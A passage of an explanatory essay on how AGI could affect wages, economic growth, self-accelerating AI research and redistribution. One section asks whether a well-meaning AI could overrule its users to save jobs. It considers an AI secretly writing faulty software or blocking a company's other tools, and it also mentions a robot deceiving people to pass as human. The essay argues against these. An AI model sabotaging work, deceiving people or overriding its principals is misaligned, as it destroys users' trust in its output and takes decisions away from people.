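It also assumes that workers receive the full value of what they add. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI could become so rich that they gain overwhelming political power and change how income is divided. Benzell points out that compute is the only kind of capital in Restrepo's model, so the model cannot show what would happen if investors stopped making equipment for people because making AI was more profitable. Workers with worn-out tools would produce less than they did before AGI, whether or not they lived in a separate zone.

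### How wages can collapse while workers gain

Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse once machines can do everything. Their result and Restrepo's can both be right, because Korinek and Suh measure the fall from a partly automated economy, while Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy without AI. In Korinek and Suh's main model, the collapse erases only the gains workers had made since automation began.

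The economy with designers and repairers can show both results at once. Suppose it has 3,600 units of compute, but AI can only design. Everyone works in repairs, which are scarce compared with design, so output is 1,200 and the wage is 6. When AI learns to do repairs too, output rises to 2,000 and the wage drops to 2. Workers lose two-thirds of their pay but still earn twice what they would without AI.

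For people working now, the comparison with today's economy, which is already partly automated, matters more. Thompson and colleagues therefore consider it unclear whether workers would benefit from full automation. They cite research by Thompson and the economist David Autor showing that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, which start from a labour share close to today's, wages that collapse fall to a little over a third of their initial level, a loss that Restrepo's proof does not rule out.

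### A gradual change or a sudden one

How abruptly pay changes depends on what limits automation. If AI can already do the work but there are too few chips to run it, pay changes gradually. In the example, the first 100 units of compute slowly replace the 50 designers, who move into repairs, and the wage stays at 1. Between 100 and 400 units, additional compute increases design output, which makes repairs more valuable, and the wage rises from 1 to 2. At 400 units, it becomes worthwhile to use compute for repairs too, and the wage levels off.

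Restrepo shows that total wages rise throughout such a transition if more of one kind of work makes the other kinds more valuable. Machines take over each occupation's tasks in order, starting with those that need the least compute. Pay in an occupation can fall temporarily as its easier tasks are automated, but workers have time to move to the harder ones.

If chips are plentiful but algorithms are not yet good enough, wages can jump. In the example, pay climbs to 6 while machines cannot do repairs, then falls to 2 as soon as they can. When machines take over one of an occupation's several tasks, its pay can rise or fall, depending on how much the economy gains. When they take over the last one, its pay always falls, because the workers have no other task to move to and their skill is no longer scarce. Until then, workers whose tasks machines cannot do may earn far more than everyone else.

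Lichtenberg thinks 2026 looks more like this sudden transition. US construction workers on data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32% more than those on other projects, and some electricians earn $260,000. This higher pay is weak evidence, because a building boom would raise electricians' pay even if AI had replaced nobody. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with some tasks automated once compute gets cheaper and others once AI improves. An accountant's pay might then fall gradually over ten years, while a translator's pay might halve in a single year.

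### When land and raw materials are scarce

Restrepo's guarantee holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land, energy and materials, and would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Benzell gives the example of people who go into the forest for wood to make a knife and find that AI has already used it.

Korinek and Suh add such a resource to their model. Once machines can do everything, the wage in this version is

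wage = α · A · (M / (K + L))^(1−α)

M is the fixed amount of land or minerals, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and A is general productivity. The exponent, 1 − α, is the share of income that goes to the owners of the fixed resource, which Korinek and Suh set at 10%. As machines multiply, each worker or machine has less of the resource to work with, and the wage falls. If the total number of machines and workers grows tenfold, the wage falls by 21%, and if it grows a thousandfold, the wage halves. With a share of 30%, a thousandfold increase cuts the wage by 87%.

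Without machines, K would be zero and the wage would be higher, so in this case AGI can leave workers worse off than if nobody had invented it. The fixed resource can also reduce wages well before machines can do everything. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, adding the fixed resource makes wages peak after about ten years instead of rising forever, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than machines.

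Restrepo accepts that the proof fails when resources are scarce, but expects the effect to be limited because AGI would also help people find more energy and use land better. Even if it didn't, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources could not fall. That would reassure a farmer who owns the farm more than someone who rents a flat, since rents could rise while wages fell.

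### Why having work may not mean having a living

In the example, comparative advantage keeps people in work because they specialise in repairs, even though machines can do those too. But it determines only which work people should do. Machines are plentiful enough to do both kinds of work, so the cost of using them sets the price of both, and people have to accept that price. The resulting wage may not cover the cost of staying alive, as with the horses that tractors replaced.

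A person eats about 2,400 kilocalories a day, or 2.8 kilowatt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the same amount of electricity costs 28 cents. If a machine could do a day's human work on that much electricity, and the hardware cost almost nothing, no employer would pay a person much more than 28 cents a day. People could still find jobs at that wage, but it wouldn't buy them enough food.

For wages to fall below the cost of survival, food would have to stay expensive while everything machines make became cheap. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) describes how this could happen if machines and farms competed for the same scarce land. As AI systems multiplied, land would become more valuable for running computers than for growing crops. When only people could work, wages could not stay below the cost of survival for long, because hunger reduced the number of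 workers until pay recovered. Wages could stay that low if machines could work for less than a person needs to eat.

Barnett also says wages might fall sooner, because companies may be able to add AI workers much faster than anyone can build the railways, factories and roads that make work productive. Doubling the US rail network would take decades of planning and permits, while the world's computing power doubles every few years or faster. Millions of new AI workers would then share the same infrastructure, and each additional worker, human or AI, would add less to output. But AI could also speed up construction and invention, so Barnett thinks wages could plausibly rise for many years.

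Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run, because technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that growth must eventually stop, but it does little to show that growth will stop within a century. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. Benzell and Fradkin are more hopeful. Benzell puts the chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than today at 70%, and Fradkin puts it at 80%.

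People differ in how much they have to offer that machines don't. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that employ both people and AI. In the model, a worker with exactly the same abilities as the AI is worth the cost of one machine, and others are worth more to firms that need their strengths. In one simulation, as AI becomes more capable, people who are good at producing things stop working because employers offer less than they could get elsewhere or by staying at home. People who are good at coordinating others keep their jobs by directing teams of AI workers, but their pay falls.

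Wages could fall below subsistence without anyone starving. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as their wages collapse, because they would have other income, such as returns on investments. They have a stake in that view, since their company, Mechanize, aims to automate work. People without investments would depend on governments or charity.

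How far wages fall depends on whether productivity grows fast enough to make up for machines using scarce resources. With Korinek and Suh's 10% share, productivity growth of 1% a year for a century would offset a roughly 20,000-fold increase in machines and workers. If all machines grew in number as fast as the world's AI compute is growing now, that increase would take about ten years, and productivity would have to grow about 10% a year to keep wages level.

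## How fast could AI make the economy grow, and what would slow it?

Productivity growth of 10% a year would be far outside historical experience. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an essay by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who notes that none of electricity, engines, antibiotics or computers seems to have changed this long-run rate. Perhaps the economy needed all of them just to keep growing at 2%, and AI will also only sustain that rate. But AI might raise the rate, because it can take over much of the work of inventing.

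Models of wages usually leave out the possibility that automation speeds itself up. Korinek and Suh, for example, choose how many tasks machines take over each year and then work out what happens to pay. In models of a fast takeoff, the pace of automation depends on research, and AI does part of that research, so more automation can lead to faster automation. How much faster depends on the tasks that still need people.

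### How weak links limit growth

In the example of the restaurant, with an elasticity of 0.5 between cooking and serving, even unlimited cooking could at most double the number of meals. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general rule for a whole economy. Suppose a group of tasks earns a share s of all income, and machines become able to do unlimited amounts of those tasks. With an elasticity of σ, total output grows by a factor of

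(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is one, so the factor is 1/(1 − s). The table shows how many times larger the economy would become.

| Income share of the automated tasks | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

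Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited software would make the country about 2% richer. Jones's essay calculates that if AI did all mental work, and that work made up half of the economy's inputs, output would rise by only 19%, which matches an elasticity of 0.2. The same change would double output at 0.5 and multiply it by eight at 0.75, so the result depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists have not settled.

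Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is low. Most studies of capital and labour find an elasticity below one, and one review of them puts the average at 0.3. The recent history of computers is also consistent with a low elasticity. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought so much of it that its share rose.

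The calculation still understates what automation could do, because it doesn't count what displaced workers could produce in other jobs. If AI took over half the economy's work and the people who used to do it doubled the output of the other half, then at an elasticity of 0.5, total output would rise fourfold instead of twofold. The calculation also leaves out inventions, even though research is mental work too and more of it would improve the machines that do everything else.

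### What automation has contributed since 1950

To study how automation and invention reinforce each other, Jones and Tonetti needed a record of which tasks machines had taken over in the past, but nobody had compiled one. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and to judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. They call this their "heroic measurement".

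By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year, they took on an average of 1.7% of the tasks still done by people. Jones and Tonetti combined this rate with official figures on output, capital and labour, and concluded that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Apart from the effect of longer education, people have barely improved at individual tasks. Without a computer, a graduate today would probably invert a matrix no faster than one in 1950.

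Growth therefore came mostly from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept getting better after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Faster looms and better tractors would soon have made little difference, because the tasks people still did would have limited output.

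These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the gap shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, leaving almost no evidence that machines improved much faster than people. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the 87% falls to 57%. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of Jones and Tonetti's February talk, puts automation's contribution at around half. Jones and Tonetti warn in their March draft that the numbers may change again.

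### Two simulated futures

In their simulations, Jones and Tonetti let the pace of automation depend on research. Part of the economy's output pays for research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including some research tasks. Output then rises and pays for more research.

If machines keep improving as they have in US business since 1950, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In a much faster simulation, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where they have outpaced people by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. No real economy could produce an infinite amount, so this result means that growth would accelerate until something outside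 the model stopped it. In a later version of the fast simulation, from Jones's slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (May 2026), growth reaches 13% by 2040.

The fast simulation begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the usual US rate, so the economy has not followed it so far. But the slow one comes surprisingly close to an explosion too. Jones and Tonetti offer a rough test of whether growth will eventually explode:

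feedback ≈ (people's own improvement + 1.43 × automation rate) / growth of total output

The 1.43 is 1/(1 − 0.3), where 0.3 is the elasticity. If the feedback is above one, it is strong enough for growth to explode. In the slow simulation, people improve by 0.5% a year, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, and total output grows by 3% a year, including one percentage point from population growth. The feedback is then about 0.98. In the fast simulation, where machines take over 4% of the remaining tasks each year, it is about 2.1. With these figures, the feedback reaches one at an automation rate of 1.75% a year, just above the historical 1.7%.

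Weak links matter mainly because they delay the acceleration. The fast simulation takes about 40 years to reach an explosion, even with feedback twice as strong as an explosion requires. In the slow simulation, growth is still below 3% a year in 2100, though it would eventually settle at around 19%.

Growth after that depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If they can, growth explodes, but if 3% of tasks will always need people, it eventually drops to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. In the slow simulation, nobody could tell these futures apart for the next 75 years. If some tasks always need people, nearly all income ends up going to labour, because machines have made everything else abundant, while labour's share falls to zero if machines take over every task. In this model, the tasks that hold back growth also keep people in paid work, so an economy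 could not have explosive growth and still depend on human labour.

### When AI research speeds itself up

Modeling research differently brings the explosion much closer. Suppose an AI company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. If the researchers double the efficiency of the software, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy ideas run out, so the next doubling takes more work. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, twice as many researchers finish it in three-quarters of the time. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take nine months and the third less than seven, and infinitely many would fit into four years. If each doubling instead took three times as much work as the last, progress would slow down, with doublings taking 12 months, then 18, then 27.

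*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to a network of research fields where progress in one can speed up progress in another. Better software can speed up research on chips, and better chips speed up research on software. Higher output also pays for more research of every kind. The paper shows that growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

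Small contributions from other fields can therefore make progress speed up instead of slowing down. If each doubling of its software took 2.5 times as much work as the last, the company in the example would slow down without those contributions. But if each doubling also led to 40% more computing power, through better designs and bigger budgets, the company could run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. Each doubling would then take about a tenth less time than the one before.

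In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on recent trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. Most human work would still be unautomated when the process began, as Yudkowsky expected. But Davidson and colleagues assume that AI can do all software research, including the parts that people still do in 2026.

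Automating production without research has a more limited effect. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) discusses work by Trammell and Korinek showing that, with enough automation, machines can in effect reproduce themselves. The number of workers then no longer limits growth, because the machines' output pays for more machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, this allows extraordinary but steady growth of 18% a year.

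Korinek and Suh also consider an extension in which machines take over research. General productivity then grows faster, which raises the return on all inputs, including labour. When the wage collapses in their main simulations, it falls to a little over a third of its starting level. Productivity growth of 5% a year after that would restore the wage in about 21 years, and growth of 10% would restore it in about 11. Faster growth could therefore restore much of the lost pay, unless scarce land and energy absorbed the gains.

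Restrepo finds that growth does not explode if compute grows at a fixed rate, even when machines can do all the work on which growth depends. In the economy of designers and repairers, output was half of total compute plus a fixed contribution from people, so once compute is plentiful, doubling it roughly doubles output. Steady growth can still be very fast. AI compute has recently been growing 2.6-fold a year, and if all the machinery in Restrepo's broad definition of compute grew at that rate, output would too. For growth to keep accelerating, compute or AI efficiency would have to grow at an ever faster rate, as they can in the model by Davidson and colleagues.

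### How quickly could the last human tasks disappear?

Jones and Tonetti agree with Davidson and colleagues that weak links hold growth back and that growth could explode if machines removed them. Davidson and colleagues find that weak links do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. The two groups differ mainly in how quickly they assume machines will take over the remaining tasks.

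ChatGPT estimated that people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. Historically, machines have taken over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, and at that rate it would take about 170 years for the human share to fall to 1%. It would take a little over 70 years at 4%, the rate in the computer industry, and just over four years if machines took over half the remaining tasks every year. Jones and Tonetti allow the rate to rise as research improves, but they start from decades of data on tractors, machine tools and computers, while Davidson and colleagues start from the recent progress of AI.

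Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers Jones and Tonetti's method very reasonable for measuring past automation but sees little in their model that is specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves every machine, so AI research cannot advance faster than research on plumbing, for example. Companies also cannot direct research at bottleneck tasks, although they would have a strong incentive to do so. The model's estimate of how hard it is to find new ideas comes from a period when no machine could read the scientific literature or suggest an experiment. Coey adds that companies could expand a workforce of AI systems by investing in it, which would loosen the model's main constraint, the slow growth of human labour. Davidson and colleagues answer part of this criticism by modelling AI research separately.

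The blogger Bayesian Investor disputes the assumption that physical work will resist automation for long. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general work by around 2030, and the economy to grow at least 30% a year by 2040. The elasticity would then matter much less, because the remaining weak links would be constraints like energy supply rather than people. The blogger also notes that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

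Jones can cite similar forecasts that came too soon. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, a US military research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, since they do much besides reading scans. Both cases involved AI that could do only one thing, so they are weaker evidence about systems that can learn many tasks. But driving and treating patients take place in the physical world, where mistakes can do serious harm and approval is slow, and general intelligence does not remove those obstacles.

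History therefore seems a poor guide to office work and research, where AI has already advanced much faster than earlier machines did. It is probably a better guide to construction, care and manufacturing. An intelligence explosion confined to software might happen quickly while the rest of the economy took decades to follow, unless the new AI also solved robotics.

Weak links do not slow AI's dangers the way they slow economic growth. Jones warns that they could even make the dangers arrive faster, because damaging one link can disable a whole chain. An AI system with exceptional programming skills could not run the financial system alone, but someone could use it to hack that system.

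### Whether automation can pay for itself

Rapid automation also needs a great deal of money for chips, power stations and robots. Some of it comes from workers' savings, which shrink if automation cuts their pay. Edhan and Hellman show that automation could therefore reduce the funding it depends on. They use "breakaway" to mean the point when the owners of machines and AI save enough from their own income to pay for all further automation.

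Suppose workers earn 60 and save 20%, while owners earn 40 and save 30%. Each group saves 12, and the total of 24 just covers the cost of an automation programme. Automation then cuts wages to 40, but owners' income rises only to 50 because some displaced workers have not found other jobs. Workers now save 8 and owners save 15, for a total of 23. This is one less than the programme needs, so it has to slow down. If owners' income later reached 80, they would save 24, and automation could continue without workers' savings.

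In Edhan and Hellman's model, adding AI workers always increases owners' savings, but it can raise or lower human workers' total income, depending on how closely AI substitutes for people. Total pay can also fall while pay in the remaining jobs rises, because there are fewer jobs. Pay rose, for example, for the scarce electricians on data-centre projects. Investors who foresee falling wages have reason to rely less on workers' savings before those savings run out.

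The model is theoretical and does not estimate how close any country is to breakaway. A shortage of savings seems more likely to delay the automation of a whole economy than to stop an AI company from improving its software. Improving software needs far less investment and can attract money from around the world. A shortage could still matter for the slower part of the process, when companies would have to build millions of robots.

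### How much AI research AI does now

The six-year simulation depends on AI taking over software research completely, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how far this has gone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

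A doubling in seven months is fast, but the 46% covers only the tasks staff handed over to AI, not all research. Staff probably keep the tasks they expect AI to fail at. Weak links also limit progress inside a laboratory. With an elasticity of 0.5, research would go twice as fast if AI instantly did half the work and people did the rest at their old speed. It would get much faster only as AI took over the other half.

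The speed of growth also depends on whether AI improves mainly through better ideas or more chips, because AI can produce ideas without waiting for a factory. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, fewer than outsiders usually assume. That supports the idea of a software-driven explosion. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

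Faster progress in AI does not by itself show that an explosion has begun. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. AI did very little research on its own in early 2024. The speedup began at about the time companies introduced models trained to reason step by step. Humans invented that method, and later models may or may not bring a comparable advance.

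Outsiders have trouble checking how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities AI needs for research are also becoming harder to measure. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information but then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public see how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee that work and how companies divide their compute.

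People could choose to slow AI research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose mandatory safety rules. Kaplan describes a later proposal by Pachocki for companies to adopt common limits on their models' capability and promise not to cross each limit until they can better understand and monitor what their AI does. One suggested measure of capability is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developers train it for particular tasks. It leaves out whatever a model learns in later training, including much of its skill at science and programming. A company that kept to such a limit while its rivals ignored it would also fall behind, much like an employer that keeps its staff while competitors automate.

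## Could a well-meaning AI prevent job loss or the harm it does?

An AI that wanted to protect workers would face the same competition. It could try to keep people in their jobs, or let the jobs disappear and replace the lost income. It could also try to preserve the bargaining power people have because governments and companies need their work. All three approaches depend on people and institutions that the AI may not control.

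### Keeping jobs by holding automation back

To keep jobs that machines could do, someone has to stop machines from doing them. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that a society reserves for people, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. If a society reserves enough work this way, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even when machines could do everything.

The number of tasks that must be reserved for people to raise wages depends on the number of machines. In the earlier economy with 100 tasks, 100 workers and 1,000 machines, full automation left output per worker at 11 and the wage at 1. If the law reserved 30 tasks for people, the wage would rise to 4.7, but output per worker would fall to 7.2. Reserving five tasks would not raise the wage, because labour stops being scarce once machines can do 91 tasks. With 9,900 machines, however, reserving five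 tasks would raise the wage from 1 to 18.5 and reduce output by 14%. Priests, judges and lawmakers do far less than 5% of today's work, so reserving even that share would have to include a lot of ordinary work.

Jobs reserved for humans may also be hard to defend. If AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones, defendants would have a strong case for being allowed to choose them. Korinek and Suh add that customers may not be able to tell whether a human is doing the work. A robot priest, for example, might make small mistakes on purpose to pass as human.

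A government could instead slow automation across the whole economy. Korinek and Suh test this in their scenario where AGI arrives after 20 years. Automation runs at its natural pace until year 14, when wages would otherwise collapse. The government then holds automation to the rate at which wages grow fastest, and wages keep growing exponentially. The economy loses little output at first, but it grows much more slowly than it could, and eventually it forgoes almost everything it could have produced with full automation.

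*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) makes a more modest case for delay, based on how slowly workers change occupation. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7% of US workers in routine jobs moved to other kinds of work each year, so about three-quarters would still have been doing routine work ten years later. In their model, automation cut these workers' incomes by 12% between 1985 and 2000, and the loss lasted until 2025. The best response would have been to tax automation technology at 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995 and then phase the tax out. This would have turned the workers' overall loss into a gain of up to 1%.

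Yet Lehr and Restrepo find no benefit from slowing the technology itself. Suppose two workers each cost $100 a day, and machines could do the first worker's job for $95 and the second's for $50. A 10% tax on the machines raises those costs to $104.50 and $55. The company keeps the first worker, which costs society only $5 a day, and still automates the second job. If the technology arrived ten years later, society would also lose the $50 a day saved on the second job during those years.

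*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) finds that slowing automation can make sense even for a government that cares only about efficiency. Displaced workers cannot easily borrow against the wages they will earn in their next job, so they have to cut their spending sharply, and companies ignore this when they automate. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that a slower pace would raise welfare by 4%, and find that important gains remain even with generous social insurance.

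Both studies assume that displaced workers can find other work. A temporary tax gives a bookkeeper time to become an electrician, but it would only postpone the loss if machines could soon do both jobs. Automation over five years would also be too fast if 2.7% of workers moved to other work each year, because only about one in eight would have left by the end.

### Why one restrained AI would not be enough

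A well-meaning AI could advise its users to automate gradually, for example by retraining staff or by not replacing people who retire. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why a company might reject this advice even if all companies would be better off if they all followed it. A company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the revenue lost when that worker spends less is spread over many companies.

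Suppose ten companies sell to each other's workers. One of them replaces a worker paid $100 a day with a machine that costs $60 a day, saving $40. The worker then spends $50 a day less on the ten companies' products, or $5 less at each. The company that automated gains $35 a day, but the ten together lose $10. Each company has a reason to automate, but if they all do, they all end up poorer. An AI that persuaded one company not to automate would cost it $35 a day for each worker it kept, and the company would still lose sales whenever the other nine laid people off.

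The trap is weaker if the owners spend their savings on the same companies' products, which replaces some of the lost demand. It also depends on workers not finding other jobs quickly. Where the trap applies, lost profits are only part of the harm. In the paper's calculations, a planner who also cared about how income was distributed would reduce automation to nearly zero.

If the same AI advised all ten companies, it could recommend restraint to all of them at once. But competition authorities might treat that as a cartel, and an eleventh company using a different AI could still undercut them.

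Whether it is worth restoring lost jobs also depends on when a government acts. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models companies that choose between replacing workers with AI and using AI to help them. Companies that keep workers also keep up demand for each other's products. If enough companies still do this, it can be worth the government persuading the rest to rebuild their workforces. If too few do, the best plan may be to finish automating, because a company that rehired would find few customers with wages to spend. The more rebuilding costs, the earlier the government has to act.

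Countries face similar pressure. If one restricts automation and another does not, the second country's goods become cheaper and investors move there. An agreement could prevent this if it covered every country able to mass-produce advanced chips and robots. One such plan, by Larsen and colleagues, would confine AI-run industry to closely monitored special zones and cap the total production of robots and compute, with companies bidding for permits to build them. Governments would have to trust each other's inspections, and a country that secretly broke the cap could gain a large economic and military advantage.

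A single AI system far more powerful than all others could set the pace of automation without any agreement. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) consider such dominance extremely dangerous, because nobody could do anything if whoever controlled the system were corrupt or a later transfer of power went wrong. They also think such dominance is unlikely, because they expect several competing AI developers and slower progress than the most aggressive forecasts predict.

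### Would it be acceptable for AI to overrule its users?

An AI might be able to protect jobs without having the right to do so. Suppose an insurance company asks its AI to write software that will replace 200 claims clerks. The AI could warn the company about the harm and suggest alternatives, or it could openly refuse, as a human programmer may. Both responses leave the decision with people, since the company can ignore the warning or use another system.

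Writing faulty software on purpose would be much worse. The company couldn't know which of the AI's other work to trust, and neither could a hospital that used the same AI. If the AI went further and stopped the company from using any other tool, it would exercise power over people who had broken no law. It might also be wrong about what is best. The clerks would keep their jobs, but customers would pay more for insurance, and people disagree about how much that matters.

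The AP-NORC poll found that most Americans want both to protect workers and to keep AI under human control. An AI that overruled its users to save jobs would protect workers but weaken human control. The case for overruling users is stronger if the harm is irreversible and governments are unable to act, but a mistaken AI could use the same justification. An elected government could instead restrict automation, and AI systems could refuse requests that broke the law. This would give jobs some protection and keep people in charge.

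### Replacing wages with payments or shares

If people need income more than they need the work itself, taxing machines is cheaper than banning them. In the economy with 1,000 machines, reserving 30 tasks for workers gives them 4.7 each and leaves the owners of the machines 2.5 per worker. Under full automation, workers would earn 1 each and the owners would receive 10 per worker. A 37% tax on the owners' income, paid out to workers, would raise each worker's income to 4.7 and leave the owners 6.3 per worker. Both groups would do at least as well as with reserved jobs, provided the tax did not discourage too much investment.

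As machines multiply, a lower tax rate is enough to fund the same payments to workers. In the economy of designers and repairers, each of the 100 workers earned 2 when there were 39,600 units of compute, and the owners of compute received 19,800. A 10% tax on the owners would give each worker another 19.8, nearly ten times the wage. When there were only 400 units of compute, the same tax would have given each worker 0.2. If AI made the economy much richer, generous payments could therefore be easy to afford, but a government would still have to collect and distribute the money.

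*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main ways to redistribute the gains from AI. A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Universal basic capital gives everyone part ownership of companies or machines, and so a right to part of the profits. Basic capital works only if people cannot sell their shares, because otherwise ownership would soon become concentrated again.

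Ownership matters because it is much more unequal than earnings. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, US incomes before taxes and benefits score 0.42. Wealth scores 0.75 and ownership of listed shares over 0.9. If wages stop being the main source of income, the distribution of income will come to resemble that of wealth.

In the model of Growiec and colleagues, production needs physical capital and instructions, which can come from people or from AI. Once AI can provide all the instructions, developers can copy the software onto any available chip, so instructions become plentiful. Chips and robots remain scarce, so nearly all income goes to their owners. A "token tax" on the use of AI models (tokens are the small pieces of text that models process) can reduce inequality at first, but it raises less and less money as AI software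 earns a shrinking share of income.

| Policy | Long-run effect on inequality of wealth | Long-run effect on inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital, including compute and robots, to fund a basic income | None | Lower |
| Sale of permits for compute and robots to fund a basic income | None | Lower |
| Tax on land or energy to fund a basic income | None | Somewhat lower |
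| Tax on consumption to fund a basic income | None | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on the use of AI models to fund a basic income | None | None |

These results are theoretical and give only the direction of each effect. The conclusion about the token tax also assumes that each input is paid roughly what it contributes. If one company controlled the best AI and could charge far more than it cost to run, software might keep earning a large share of income, and taxing its use would still raise money.

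A basic income also has to grow with the economy. If it began at 20% of average income and stayed fixed while output grew by 18% a year, it would be worth less than 4% of average income after ten years. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for slower increases, move their capital abroad or hide its value. Growiec and colleagues favour shares in capital partly because these grow automatically. Land is harder to hide or move, but natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income, too little to support a whole population.

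No country has yet adopted a permanent universal basic income. Trials of cash payments mostly find small effects on how much people work, but they took place in economies where other people's labour still paid for most public spending.

### Who would pay people in countries with little compute?

All of these policies depend on tax revenue. A country where many people answer calls and keep accounts for foreign companies could lose that work to AI running elsewhere. The wages would disappear, and the profits would go to shareholders and governments abroad. The country's own government would then have more people to support and less revenue.

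Growiec and colleagues model foreign ownership by assuming that the profits leave the country. Its citizens are then poorer overall, although inequality among them may fall because fewer of them own the machines. The effect on these citizens is the same whether the profits go to foreign investors or to an AI system that has become independent of its owners.

Such a country could charge foreign companies for land and electricity if they built data centres there, and it could tax what they sell to its citizens. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to make companies contribute to a basic capital fund in proportion to their domestic sales, which would be harder to avoid than a tax on profits. But people who had lost their wages would buy less, so taxes or contributions based on sales would raise less money in places where people needed it more.

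Otherwise, countries that own compute would have to share their income with those that do not. A global basic income could do this, but no institution has the power to tax and pay everyone. Most rich countries give less than the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income in aid. If AI made them several times richer, the same percentage would be worth much more, but voters could still withdraw it. A well-meaning AI could work out a fair way to share the income, but it could not make a parliament accept it.

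### Losing the power to bargain

Even within rich countries, people could come to rely on payments they have no power to defend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because people deliberately direct them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions have always needed human work. The importance of this need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

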